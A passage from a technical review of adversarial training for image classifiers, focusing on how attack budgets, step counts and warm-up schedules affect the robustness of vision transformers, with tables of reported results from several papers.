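*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) does follow the weights through training, again for very wide networks. It treats each batch of attacked images as a loss function chosen by an opponent, and the weight update as the learner's reply. The weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them. Standard results for online learning then guarantee that the average loss comes close to that of the best fixed network near the starting point. This kind of guarantee holds for any attacked images, so it gives no reason to prefer a particular order of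 weak and strong attacks.

### When exact attacks are not enough

An exact attack does not guarantee convergence, even for a linear classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a game in which the attack and the classifier take turns. The attack uses a simple formula to find the exact worst case for the current classifier. The classifier then refits completely to the attacked data, and the cycle repeats.

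Features whose average value is smaller than the budget cause the trouble. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the budget is 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack lowers it by 0.3 in the first class and raises it by 0.3 in the second. The averages become −0.2 and 0.2, so the refitted classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attack then shifts the original values in the opposite direction, the averages become 0.4 and −0.4, and the weight turns positive again.

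Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough fragile features, and a strong enough penalty on large weights, a classifier trained by alternating between attack updates and classifier updates never converges. In their experiment on synthetic data, a classifier trained this way had perfect accuracy on unaltered data and zero robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, by inserting the formula for the attack into the training loss, gives a classifier that puts no weight on the fragile features.

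This is consistent with the theorem for dynamic training, which requires a strongly concave loss and small weight updates. The loss here is convex in the input, and the classifier refits completely after each attack. Ordinary adversarial training makes one small update per attack, so it is less likely to swing back and forth. The example still shows that finding the exact worst case at every round doesn't ensure a robust classifier, so getting closer to it with more attack steps doesn't ensure one either.

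### Curriculum training as online learning

Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, offer the most direct theoretical case for starting with weak attacks. Unlike the convergence theorems, theirs concerns error on new data. They bound the final network's robust error by the average training error over all rounds, plus terms that shrink with more data, plus a multiple of

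$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,W(P_{t-1}, P_t)$$

P_t is the set of attacked images in round t. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the images in one set must move to turn that set into the other. J is therefore small when the attacked images change little from round to round, and the factor t gives later changes more weight.

Shi and Liu argue that the attack should stay close to the original images at first, while the attacked images fluctuate a lot, and move further away once the fluctuations shrink. Their condition for moving further away is very strict. With a fixed radius r, a larger radius lowers J in round t only if the attacked images move by less than r/(t + 1) between rounds, which is 1% of the radius in round 99. Shi and Liu report that the fluctuations usually decrease during training, but they could decrease without falling below this threshold.

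A gradual start can also raise J. If the attack always pushed each image in the same direction, J would be zero with a fixed radius, but about r/2 with a radius that grew steadily from zero to r. Whether a gradual start lowers J therefore depends on how much the direction of the attack varies.

The theory is also about the attack radius, not the number of steps. Shi and Liu assume that every attack finds the exact maximum of the loss within its radius, and they treat limiting the steps as another way to limit the radius. That doesn't fit FGSM or Amata's two-step attack, which can both reach the edge of the allowed radius but are weak because they search poorly, which the theory doesn't model.

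Their experiments compare standard PGD training with friendly adversarial training, a method from Zhang and colleagues that stops an attack soon after it fools the network. J was lower for the friendly method with both networks they tried, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shi and Liu argue that this explains why the method makes networks more robust. But similar early-stopped attacks lowered robust accuracy in the AutoAttack tests by Pang's group, so the method may not improve robustness.

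### A theory for simplified vision transformers

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves the first such results for a transformer. Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. The model studied has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each artificial image has one patch that carries the class signal, a vector of length ‖μ‖, and the other patches contain random noise. (This μ is unrelated to the curvature in the earlier theorem.) The budget τ limits how far the attack can move each patch.

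The outcome depends on how τ compares with the signal:

| Budget per patch | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Up to about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer | Attention learns to pick out the signal, much as in ordinary training |
| Between that value and about ‖μ‖ | Attention stays nearly uniform, and the transformer acts like a linear model |
| ‖μ‖ or more | Every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

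In the first two cases, the robust training loss can become as small as desired if the signal is strong enough and there are enough images. The middle case needs a stronger signal or more data, and the guaranteed training time is longer by a factor equal to the number of patches. The robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

where C is a constant, d is the number of entries in a patch and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A budget of half the signal strength cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack.

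The training algorithm in the proof finds the exact worst case for every image at every update. It has no step count or step size, so the theory doesn't show whether PGD-2 is better or worse than PGD-10, or a rising schedule than a fixed one. The experiments don't show this either, because the main ones use PGD with 20 steps of 0.2τ, a total length of four times the budget τ.

The distinction between small and moderate budgets is more directly relevant to ε warm-up. If a moderate budget keeps attention from learning, a transformer might benefit from starting with a small one. The theorem doesn't establish this, because τ stays fixed for the whole run and attention learned under a small budget could disappear when the budget grows.

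## Easing vision transformers into adversarial training

Adversarial training of a vision transformer can fail in its first epochs, sometimes under conditions in which a ResNet trains successfully. Researchers have made early training easier with a smaller perturbation budget, milder data augmentation, weights pretrained on clean images, or attacks that ignore part of the network. Nearly all of these methods do not change the number of attack steps, so they provide only indirect evidence for increasing it during training.

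### Failures in the first epochs

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on ImageNet against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. The ResNet-50 trained normally, but the DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% accuracy under PGD-5. Its training also used heavy image augmentation with mixup, random distortions (RandAugment), and pieces of one image pasted onto another (CutMix). They concluded that the augmentation and the attack together made the images too hard to learn from.

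An augmentation curriculum prevented the collapse. It raised the strength of RandAugment's distortions from 1 to 9 over the first ten epochs, while the attack stayed the same. The DeiT-S then reached 43.95% accuracy under PGD-5 and 35.50% under AutoAttack. Training it like a ResNet, with a different optimiser and no strong augmentation, also prevented the collapse, but accuracy under PGD-100 was 8.4 points lower than with the curriculum.

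Debenedetti and colleagues later trained a DeiT-S with heavy augmentation from the first epoch, and it reached 32.70% under AutoAttack. They suspect their run succeeded because the learning rate took ten epochs to rise to its full value instead of five, but they did not test this. If they are right, large early weight updates contributed to the original collapse.

Convolutional networks can have these difficulties too, so the usual explanation, that transformers build in fewer assumptions about images and have more to learn while the attack is distorting the data, can't be complete. Bai's ResNet-50 collapsed when the group switched it to AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers. In Debenedetti's experiments, ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, failed under heavy augmentation.

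Exploding gradients are another cause of failure. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, found that ViT-B and DeiT-S stayed at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of random guessing, because the weight gradient became enormous at the start of training. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, raised their AutoAttack accuracy to 48.33% and 47.26%, respectively. It made almost no difference to two convolutional networks. Both transformers had already trained on clean ImageNet images, so their failure was not due to a lack of general image features.

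### Starting with a smaller budget

ε warm-up raises the perturbation budget in a straight line over the first W epochs:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon \cdot \min(t/W,\; 1)$$

With W = 10 and a final budget of 4/255, the attack can change each colour value by up to 2/255 at epoch 5 and by the full 4/255 from epoch 10.

A step schedule keeps the budget at full size and changes how thoroughly the attack searches it. The one-pixel loss from the discussion of catastrophic overfitting illustrates the difference. That loss is 1 + 0.7d − 0.1d² for a pixel brightened by d levels.

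| Attack | Final brightening | Loss reached | Highest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small steps, budget of 8 levels | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One full-size step, budget of 8 levels | 8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| One full-size step, budget of 2 levels | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Warm-up, which gradually increases the perturbation budget, tends to make the early search for adversarial examples more accurate, because the worst-case perturbation is milder and one attack step still finds it. Increasing the number of attack steps during training instead makes the early search coarser, because the full budget leaves the worst case unchanged and one step misses it.

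Debenedetti's group tested warm-up on XCiT-N12, a transformer with only three million parameters, using ImageNet-100. They trained with a one-step attack throughout and measured robustness with APGD-CE, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Warm-up (epochs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.46% | 30.48% | baseline |
| 5 | 52.04% | 32.86% | +2.38 |
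| 10 | 54.62% | 33.84% | +3.36 |
| 20 | 56.10% | 34.88% | +4.40 |
| 30 | 56.12% | 34.54% | +4.06 |

The network without warm-up trained poorly in the first few epochs but did not collapse. Twenty epochs of warm-up added 4.4 points of robust accuracy and 7.6 points of clean accuracy. Pang's group had seen no such gain on ResNets, and Debenedetti and colleagues attributed the difference to the transformer's weaker built-in assumptions. The two studies also used different datasets, attacks and augmentation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

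### A much smaller gain on full ImageNet

The group trained XCiT-S12, a network with 26 million parameters, on the full ImageNet dataset. They started from the standard transformer recipe and added one change at a time.

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Change in AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| Add ε warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
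| Then use light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
| Then raise weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

The gain from warm-up amounts to 33 of the 5,000 test images, and it could be due to chance because no runs were repeated. In this sequence, reducing the augmentation clearly mattered far more than easing in the attack.

The group added warm-up before reducing the heavy augmentation that was limiting the network's performance, and did not test the finished recipe without warm-up. The table therefore doesn't show how much warm-up helps when augmentation is light, where it may help more or not at all.

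The gain on full ImageNet is probably small because each epoch has ten times as many weight updates as on ImageNet-100, so the network has time to catch up after a slow start. The warm-up was not too short, since ten epochs of ImageNet at 512 images per batch contain about 25,000 updates, compared with about 5,000 in twenty epochs of ImageNet-100. The small gain also does not contradict the ImageNet-100 result, which came from a much smaller network and an easier test.

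Warm-up was more important at a budget of 8/255, where the standard recipe failed on XCiT-S12 and the group added warm-up to get a usable baseline. However, ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation failed at 4/255 both with and without warm-up.

### Starting from a network trained on clean images

The benefit of light augmentation depends on the starting weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks with a two-step attack for 50 epochs, starting either from random weights or from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

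| Network | Random start, light augmentation | Clean-trained start, light augmentation | Clean-trained start, heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

Starting from clean-trained weights helped the transformer by 7.3 points and the convolutional network by 4.5. After such a start, heavy augmentation did not harm the ViT-S and helped the ConvNeXt-T considerably, but a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train from random weights. The 9.42-point gain from lighter augmentation is therefore a result about training from scratch. The 50 epochs do not include the training that produced the clean weights.

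Switching to adversarial training is harder when the dataset changes too. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on clean images and adversarially trained them on smaller datasets, such as photographs of car models. On the car dataset, with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy on clean validation images stayed below 5% until about epoch 25 of 50. Longer delays came with worse final results.

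Their remedy extends ε warm-up with an opening phase of training on clean images:

$$\varepsilon_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Setting T₁ = 0 gives ordinary warm-up. The group used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, with seven attack steps throughout. Each cell below lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step APGD attack at 4/255.

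| Network | Cars, fixed budget | Cars, schedule | Caltech256, fixed budget | Caltech256, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12.70%, 4.90% | 73.40%, 19.10% | 68.14%, 41.64% | 78.73%, 41.69% |
| Swin-B | 60.20%, 29.70% | 84.70%, 43.20% | 79.97%, 57.16% | 85.43%, 56.39% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.60%, 43.20% | 88.90%, 57.70% | 83.27%, 61.54% | 89.41%, 61.45% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.20%, 2.90% | 70.00%, 19.30% | 67.47%, 40.02% | 76.55%, 34.74% |

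The difficult runs on cars succeeded with the schedule. The gain for the Swin transformer held under AutoAttack, where its accuracy was 42.00% with the schedule and 29.90% with the fixed budget. On Caltech256, where the fixed budget already worked, the schedule raised clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed the same or fell.

The two convolutional networks also benefited, so the problem is not specific to transformers. It seems to come from exposing useful but fragile features to a strong attack too suddenly. When Ngnawé and colleagues started from networks that were already robust, the schedule often lowered robust accuracy, in one case from 56.50% to 49.90% for a Swin transformer on aircraft photographs.

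They also varied the two turning points, using the Swin transformer on cars. Their fixed-budget baseline scored about two points higher in this comparison than in the main results.

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20% | 31.90% |
| 0 | 12 | 67.70% | 40.20% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.40% | 44.70% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90% | 1.40% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70% | 43.20% |
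| 12 | 50 | 84.80% | 35.80% |

Jumping from no attack to the full budget at epoch 12 broke the network, and it never recovered, although the same kind of jump had worked on Gupta's convolutional networks. A ramp that lasted until epoch 50 left no epochs at the full budget and reduced robustness.

### Dropping attention gradients and masking perturbations

Mo and colleagues weaken the early attack in two ways that make use of the transformer's structure. Attention random dropping (ARD) changes the gradient that the attack follows. Each block of a transformer adds the output of its attention layer, A(z), to its input z. On the backward pass, this part of the block multiplies the gradient by ∂A/∂z + 1, where the 1 stands for the path around the attention layer. ARD replaces the factor with

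$$u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1$$

and sets u to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise. Perturbation random masking (PRM) instead erases the perturbation on a random share k of the patches before each attack step. At epoch n of a warm-up lasting n_w epochs, both p and k equal 1 − n/n_w, so both methods fade out. Together they work as follows:

1. For each batch, switch off the attention gradient in each block with probability p.
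2. Start the attack from a random perturbation within the budget.
3. Erase the perturbation on a share k of the patches.
4. Take a PGD step along the altered gradient and project the result back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken all its steps.
6. Update the weights with the ordinary gradient.

The version above follows the paper's text. The paper's algorithm listing instead draws u from a Bernoulli distribution with parameter p, which by the usual convention would keep the gradient with probability p and reverse the schedule.

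At the start of the warm-up, both methods come close to removing the attack. A ViT or DeiT classifies from a class token, an extra vector that receives information from the patches only through attention. When every attention gradient is switched off, the gradient with respect to the image is zero, so PGD cannot change the image. PRM with k = 1 erases the whole perturbation before every step, so only the last step's change remains. In the group's CIFAR-10 runs, that change was 2/255 out of a budget of 8/255.

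As k falls, each patch keeps more of its earlier steps. For a ten-step attack, the average number of steps since a patch last lost its perturbation is (1 − (1 − k)¹⁰)/k, counting from the start of the attack if it never did. With a ten-epoch warm-up, this gives:

| Epoch | Share of patches masked | Average steps that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 6.5 |
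| 10 | 0% | 10.0 |

PRM thus behaves somewhat like a step schedule within each patch. It saves no computation because the attack still calculates all ten gradients. It also makes the early perturbations smaller.

The CIFAR-10 networks had first trained on clean ImageNet pictures, and then trained for 40 epochs with PGD-10. These are their accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Network | No warm-up | ARD | PRM | Both |
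|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06% | 49.65% | 50.01% | 50.03% |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62% | 45.45% | 45.68% | 45.99% |
| ConViT-S | 30.60% | 48.71% | 48.72% | 48.85% |
| Swin-Ti | 43.98% | 43.84% | 44.91% | 45.31% |
| Swin-B | 46.89% | 44.38% | 47.25% | 47.50% |

The 18-point gain on ConViT-S, a transformer with a mild built-in preference for nearby patches, came from improving a run that had gone badly, with only 54.03% clean accuracy without warm-up. On the other networks in the table, the combination added between 0.6 and 2.4 points. The group chose the warm-up length from four values for each network and method, which gave the new methods more chances to score well than the baseline, and reported no error bars. On Swin-S, a longer ARD warm-up improved robustness, but a longer PRM warm-up reduced it.

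On ImageNet, the group trained for only ten epochs with PGD-5 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The combination raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.81% to 34.62%, and Swin-B's from 37.91% to 38.61%. A ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs reached 50.02%, so the ViT-B baseline was far from fully trained, and the 5.81-point gain may mostly reflect faster early progress.

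### SAFER and the charge of inconsistency

In *SAFER* (2025), Gopal, Yang and colleagues criticised ARD and PRM for giving inconsistent results across settings. Mo's figures support this when ARD is used alone, as it lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Combining ARD and PRM improved AutoAttack accuracy on every network that Mo's group tested on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, though by very different amounts.

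The comparison table in *SAFER* makes two of the combination's improvements on Swin-Ti look like losses. It gives the CIFAR-10 baseline as 45.98% instead of the 43.98% in Mo's paper, and the combination's Imagenette score as 71.20% instead of 74.20%. Each figure differs by one digit, and most of the surrounding ones are identical, so these are probably copying errors.

SAFER deals with overfitting later in training and is not a warm-up. After an initial period of ordinary adversarial training, it ranks the layers by sharpness, meaning how much the loss can rise when a layer's weights move a short distance. The length of the layer's weight gradient serves as an estimate:

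$$\gamma_i \propto \sum_{x} \Big\lVert \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial w_i} \Big\rVert_2$$

Here w_i stands for the weights of layer i, and L_adv is the loss on an attacked image. SAFER freezes all but the sharpest layers, about 5% of the total. At each update, it moves the unfrozen weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It reranks the layers every ten epochs. The extra work lengthens each epoch by about 3%.

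| CIFAR-10 network | PGD training: PGD-20, AutoAttack | ARD and PRM: PGD-20, AutoAttack | SAFER: PGD-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.10%, 43.62% | 50.33%, 45.99% | 68.50%, 50.12% |
| ViT-B | 52.98%, 49.06% | 53.80%, 50.03% | 71.95%, 53.51% |
| Swin-B | 50.19%, 46.89% | 51.47%, 47.50% | 53.65%, 52.00% |

The gap of 18 points between the two tests on DeiT-Ti and ViT-B suggests gradient masking. Gopal and colleagues reject this because attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones. That is true when the same attack is used in both settings, but AutoAttack examples made on a DeiT-S reduced the DeiT-Ti's accuracy to 52.28%, well below the 68.50% it kept under a direct PGD-20 attack. PGD-20 evidently missed some adversarial examples. The AutoAttack gains of 4 to 7 points are more credible, but SAFER's networks were trained against 20 attack steps and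 Mo's against ten, so the layer selection may not account for all of the gains.

### From warm-up to a step schedule

These results support a step schedule only if an attack with fewer steps but the full budget is also easier on a transformer early in training, and by enough to matter. The evidence is mostly against this. Bai's DeiT-S collapsed under a one-step attack, which is where many step schedules begin. Debenedetti's XCiT-N12 gained from warm-up although its attack never had more than one step, so its early difficulty did not come from extra steps.

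The idea that fewer attack steps make early training easier also conflicts with the main argument for saving steps, which is that one step is enough early on because the loss is still nearly linear. If so, one step finds nearly the same perturbation as ten would, and early training is nearly as hard, so the schedule only saves computation.

A schedule that adds attack steps can also warm up ε if the perturbation grows with the step count. If the attack starts from the unaltered image and uses steps of 2/255, one step can change a colour value by up to 2/255, two steps by 4/255, and four by 8/255. The first four stages of such a schedule contain an ε warm-up, much as PRM does. Amata has no such warm-up, because even its two-step attack can use the whole perturbation budget.

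None of these papers compares the two kinds of schedule on the same transformer. A direct test would train the same network three times: with ten steps and a rising budget, with the full budget and a rising number of steps, each large enough to reach the budget's edge, and with both fixed. If only the rising budget improved on the fixed run, the size of the early perturbations would matter rather than the number of steps. If the rising step count helped as much, the premise would hold for that network.

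## How many attack steps vision transformers need

The original experiments with curriculum training, dynamic training, Amata and M-DEAT all used convolutional networks. The ideal test for a vision transformer would compare a rising step count with a fixed one at the same total compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, though their runs used different amounts of compute.

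Their method, AdvXL, has two stages. A long first stage uses a weak attack on ImageNet images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, and a short second stage uses a stronger attack on images at the usual 224 by 224. They trained a ViT-B for 200 epochs in the first stage and 20 in the second, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and varied the number of attack steps in each stage. The cost column below gives the number of forward and backward passes, with a pass on a small image counted as a quarter of a pass on a large one.

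| Steps in first stage | Steps in second stage | Cost | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 57% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 64% | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 82% | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to three during training matched the robustness of using three steps throughout, with about a third less computation. Using one step throughout lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points. The extra steps therefore improved robustness late in training but not early on, as in most of the experiments on convolutional networks. Starting with three steps instead of one also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

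The paper does not include a fixed two-step run, which would have been a fairer comparison because its computation would be about 75% on the same scale. If the effects of the two stages are additive, such a run would score about 52.4%, almost the same as the rising schedule. The results also come from single runs without AutoAttack, and the first-stage attacks differed slightly in step size.

The larger images mattered much more than the extra steps. Without the second stage, the network reached only 39.3% under PGD-20. A second stage with one attack step raised this by 11.3 points, and using three steps instead of one added another 1.9 points.

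### How close short attacks come to full strength

Extra steps can only help if a short attack leaves something to gain. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss after k steps, L_k, with the loss after 200:

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

If 200 steps raise the loss to 2.0 and one step raises it to 1.8, d₁ is −0.1, meaning the one-step attack reaches a loss 10% lower than the 200-step attack. The group chose 200 steps because the loss stopped rising after about 100. Twenty random starts on the same image also gave very similar losses, so the attack is less likely to have stopped at a poor local maximum.

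They ran attacks of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Throughout training, a one-step attack came closer to full strength on the transformer XCiT-S12 than on a ResNet-50, and the longer attacks showed a similar pattern. Short attacks were also highly effective on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, so attention cannot fully explain the difference.

The training recipe had a large effect. When the group trained XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation and low weight decay, short attacks became much less effective, even compared with the ResNet-50. Both XCiT networks used ε warm-up, so it does not explain the difference. The ResNet-50 used a different recipe, taken from Bai's group, so comparing it with XCiT mixes the effects of architecture and recipe. Training a ResNet-50 with the light recipe would help separate them.

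Debenedetti's group concluded that effective short attacks make the trained network more robust. As with FOSC, the reverse is also possible: a more robust network could make short attacks more effective. Either way, the result suggests that a well-trained transformer gains less from extra steps than a badly trained one. The result applies to a budget of 4/255, where one step is more accurate than at 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

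### When one step is too few

An average over 50,000 images can hide failures on some of them. One-step training also fell short on the largest network in the same study, XCiT-L12. This network has 104 million parameters, more than twice as many as XCiT-M12, but after one-step training its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 43.78% against 45.24%. Under PGD-10 its accuracy was higher, at 52.22% against 51.50%. Retraining XCiT-L12 with two attack steps raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%.

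The one-step network kept most of its robustness, so this was not catastrophic overfitting in its usual form. It may have been a milder version, in which the training attack failed on only some images. The paper reports one run per step count, so chance could account for part of the 3.8-point difference.

One-step training also worked poorly for other large transformers. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained several families of transformers on ImageNet using a one-step attack with a random start. At a budget of 4/255, LeViT-256 reached 33.62% accuracy under PGD-100, but the larger LeViT-384 reached only 31.04%. CaiT-S36 was also less robust than the much smaller CaiT-XXS36. When the group repeated one baseline three times, training was unstable and accuracy sometimes fell to zero. A large Swin transformer, which restricts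 attention to small windows of the image, trained steadily, so size alone does not cause the problem.

Singh and colleagues found smaller gains from extra steps on ConvNeXt. Their networks start with a ConvStem, a few convolutional layers that replace the usual division into patches. The table compares AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Network and epochs | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
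| XCiT-L12, 110 epochs | 43.78% | 47.60% | not reported |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, 50 epochs | 46.4% | 47.5% | not reported |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, 300 epochs | not reported | 49.46% | 50.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, 250 epochs | not reported | 56.14% | 56.28% |

With a third attack step, ConvNeXt-B correctly classified only seven more of the 5,000 test images under attack, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The second step seems more worthwhile on ConvNeXt-T, where it raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points with 50% more passes. Training with two steps for six times as many epochs added another 2.0 points.

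How an attack uses its two steps can matter as much as adding another step. Singh's group trained a ConvNeXt-T with two steps of ordinary PGD and again with two steps of APGD, AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD. Switching to APGD raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.4% to 46.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 72.8% to 71.0%.

### Blacksmith

One-step training of transformers can collapse completely on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the usual perturbation budget is larger. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this without slowing training by mixing one-step and two-step attacks. They fine-tuned a 12-layer ViT-B for 30 epochs.

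For each batch, Blacksmith chooses at random between two procedures:

1. **Hammering** runs a one-step attack through the whole network and updates all the weights.
2. **Forging** runs a two-step attack through the first seven layers, then passes the result directly to the classifier at the end. It uses the attacked images to update only the first six layers.

The shortcut is possible because every layer of a ViT has inputs and outputs of the same shape. Two steps through about half the layers take roughly as much computation as one step through all of them. The attack needs the seventh layer because only another attention layer can carry the patches' outputs from layer six to the class token, and from there to the classifier.

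Salmani's group protected the early layers because a disturbance that has already grown is hard for later layers to correct. They measured how far an attack moved the network's internal values after the last layer and divided that by the movement halfway through. In a run with N-FGSM, the one-step method that adds large random noise, this ratio jumped at epoch 8, when the network collapsed. The ratio was lower in training with PGD-2 and lower still with PGD-10.

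The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 30-step PGD attack with three restarts. Each entry is the average over three runs, followed by the standard deviation. This version of Blacksmith uses a random start in its one-step attack.

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.23% ± 0.93 | 18.03% ± 13.17 | 7.60% ± 10.75 |
| N-FGSM | 31.40% ± 22.20 | 24.19% ± 5.03 | 21.28% ± 1.18 |
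| PGD-2 | 43.51% ± 0.13 | 30.47% ± 0.15 | 15.86% ± 11.17 |
| Blacksmith | 44.47% ± 0.31 | 32.11% ± 0.09 | 24.17% ± 0.52 |

The large standard deviations come from runs that collapsed. N-FGSM's figures at 8/255 are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at zero. If those were the results, N-FGSM was more robust than Blacksmith when it didn't collapse, and Blacksmith's advantage was reliability. On the smaller ViT-S, N-FGSM was the most robust of the methods compared but had the lowest clean accuracy.

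PGD-2 apparently collapsed in one of three runs at 16/255, so two steps are not always enough for transformers either. The learning rate also matters, because with a different schedule PGD-2 reached 20.23% at that budget and its three runs barely differed.

Blacksmith took 14,137 seconds to train, about the same as the one-step methods and 29% less than PGD-2. Under AutoAttack, a version of Blacksmith without the random start scored 40.50% at 8/255. The ViT-B that Mo's group trained with ten steps reached 49.06%, in a different set-up. Salmani and colleagues timed PGD-10 training at 63,649 seconds but did not report its robust accuracy, so their study does not show how much robustness models lose when trained with shorter attacks.

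Blacksmith uses fewer attack steps as training progresses. Two-step batches make up 66% of the first half of the run and 33% of the second, so the average attack falls from 1.66 steps to 1.33. The researchers wanted the early layers to become robust quickly, because training might otherwise diverge, and then used more one-step batches to improve clean accuracy. They also compared this schedule with a constant share of two-step batches at 16/255, which roughly tests whether the order matters.

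| Share of two-step batches | CIFAR-10: clean, robust | CIFAR-100: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 33% throughout | 73.97%, 21.35% | 55.20%, 6.66% |
| 50% throughout | 72.18%, 22.00% | 53.10%, 11.09% |
| 66% throughout | 71.89%, 22.13% | 50.80%, 10.88% |
| 66%, then 33% | 72.49%, 22.04% | 52.34%, 11.21% |

The falling schedule and the constant 50% have almost the same average share and require about the same compute. Their robust accuracies differ by 0.04 and 0.12 points, too little to favour either. The comparison does not include a run that rose from 33% to 66%, which would have tested the usual argument for adding steps.

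### Making each step cheaper

A transformer can also save computation by processing fewer patches. Wu, Gu and colleagues calculate that one layer of a ViT needs about

$$12pd^2 + 2p^2d$$

operations, where p is the number of patches and d is the length of the vector for each patch. A ViT-B has d = 768 and about 200 patches. The first term is then 1.4 billion and the second only 61 million, so the cost is almost proportional to the number of patches. Removing 40% of them saves about 40% of the computation.

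Removing patches at random makes the attack worse, because the gradient no longer covers the whole picture. The group's method, Attention-Guided Adversarial Training (AGAT), keeps the patches that have the most influence on the others:

1. In each layer, compute the attention weights as usual and use them to mix information between patches.
2. For each patch, add up the attention that all the patches pay to it.
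3. Drop the 10% of patches with the lowest totals, but always keep the class token.
4. Pass the remaining patches to the next layer, which repeats the process.

Patches pass on some of their information before they are dropped. In a 12-layer network, the last layer processes 31% of the patches, and the average over all layers is 60%. AGAT drops patches only during training, so the trained network processes every patch when it is attacked.

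The table shows accuracy under PGD-100 at 4/255 and training time on ImageNet, all with one-step training.

| Network | All patches | Random dropping | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 31.20%, 20 h | 27.25%, 13 h | 31.04%, 13 h |
| ViT-S | 33.82%, 47 h | 28.91%, 33 h | 33.40%, 32 h |
| ViT-B | 33.39%, 86 h | 30.01%, 55 h | 34.78%, 56 h |
| CaiT-S36 | 32.84%, 76 h | 28.75%, 51 h | 33.17%, 53 h |

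AGAT cut the ViT-B's training time by 35% and made it slightly more robust. The gain in robustness probably comes from more stable training, since even random dropping made the runs steadier. Smaller networks, which had less trouble with instability, lost up to 0.7 points. But the ViT-B baseline is weak, far below the 50.02% that Singh's group reached under AutoAttack.

Dropping patches could also free enough time for a second attack step. With each pass taking 65% of the normal time, a two-step run would take about as long as a one-step run with all the patches. The paper uses one step throughout, so it does not test whether dropping patches to add a step would improve robustness.

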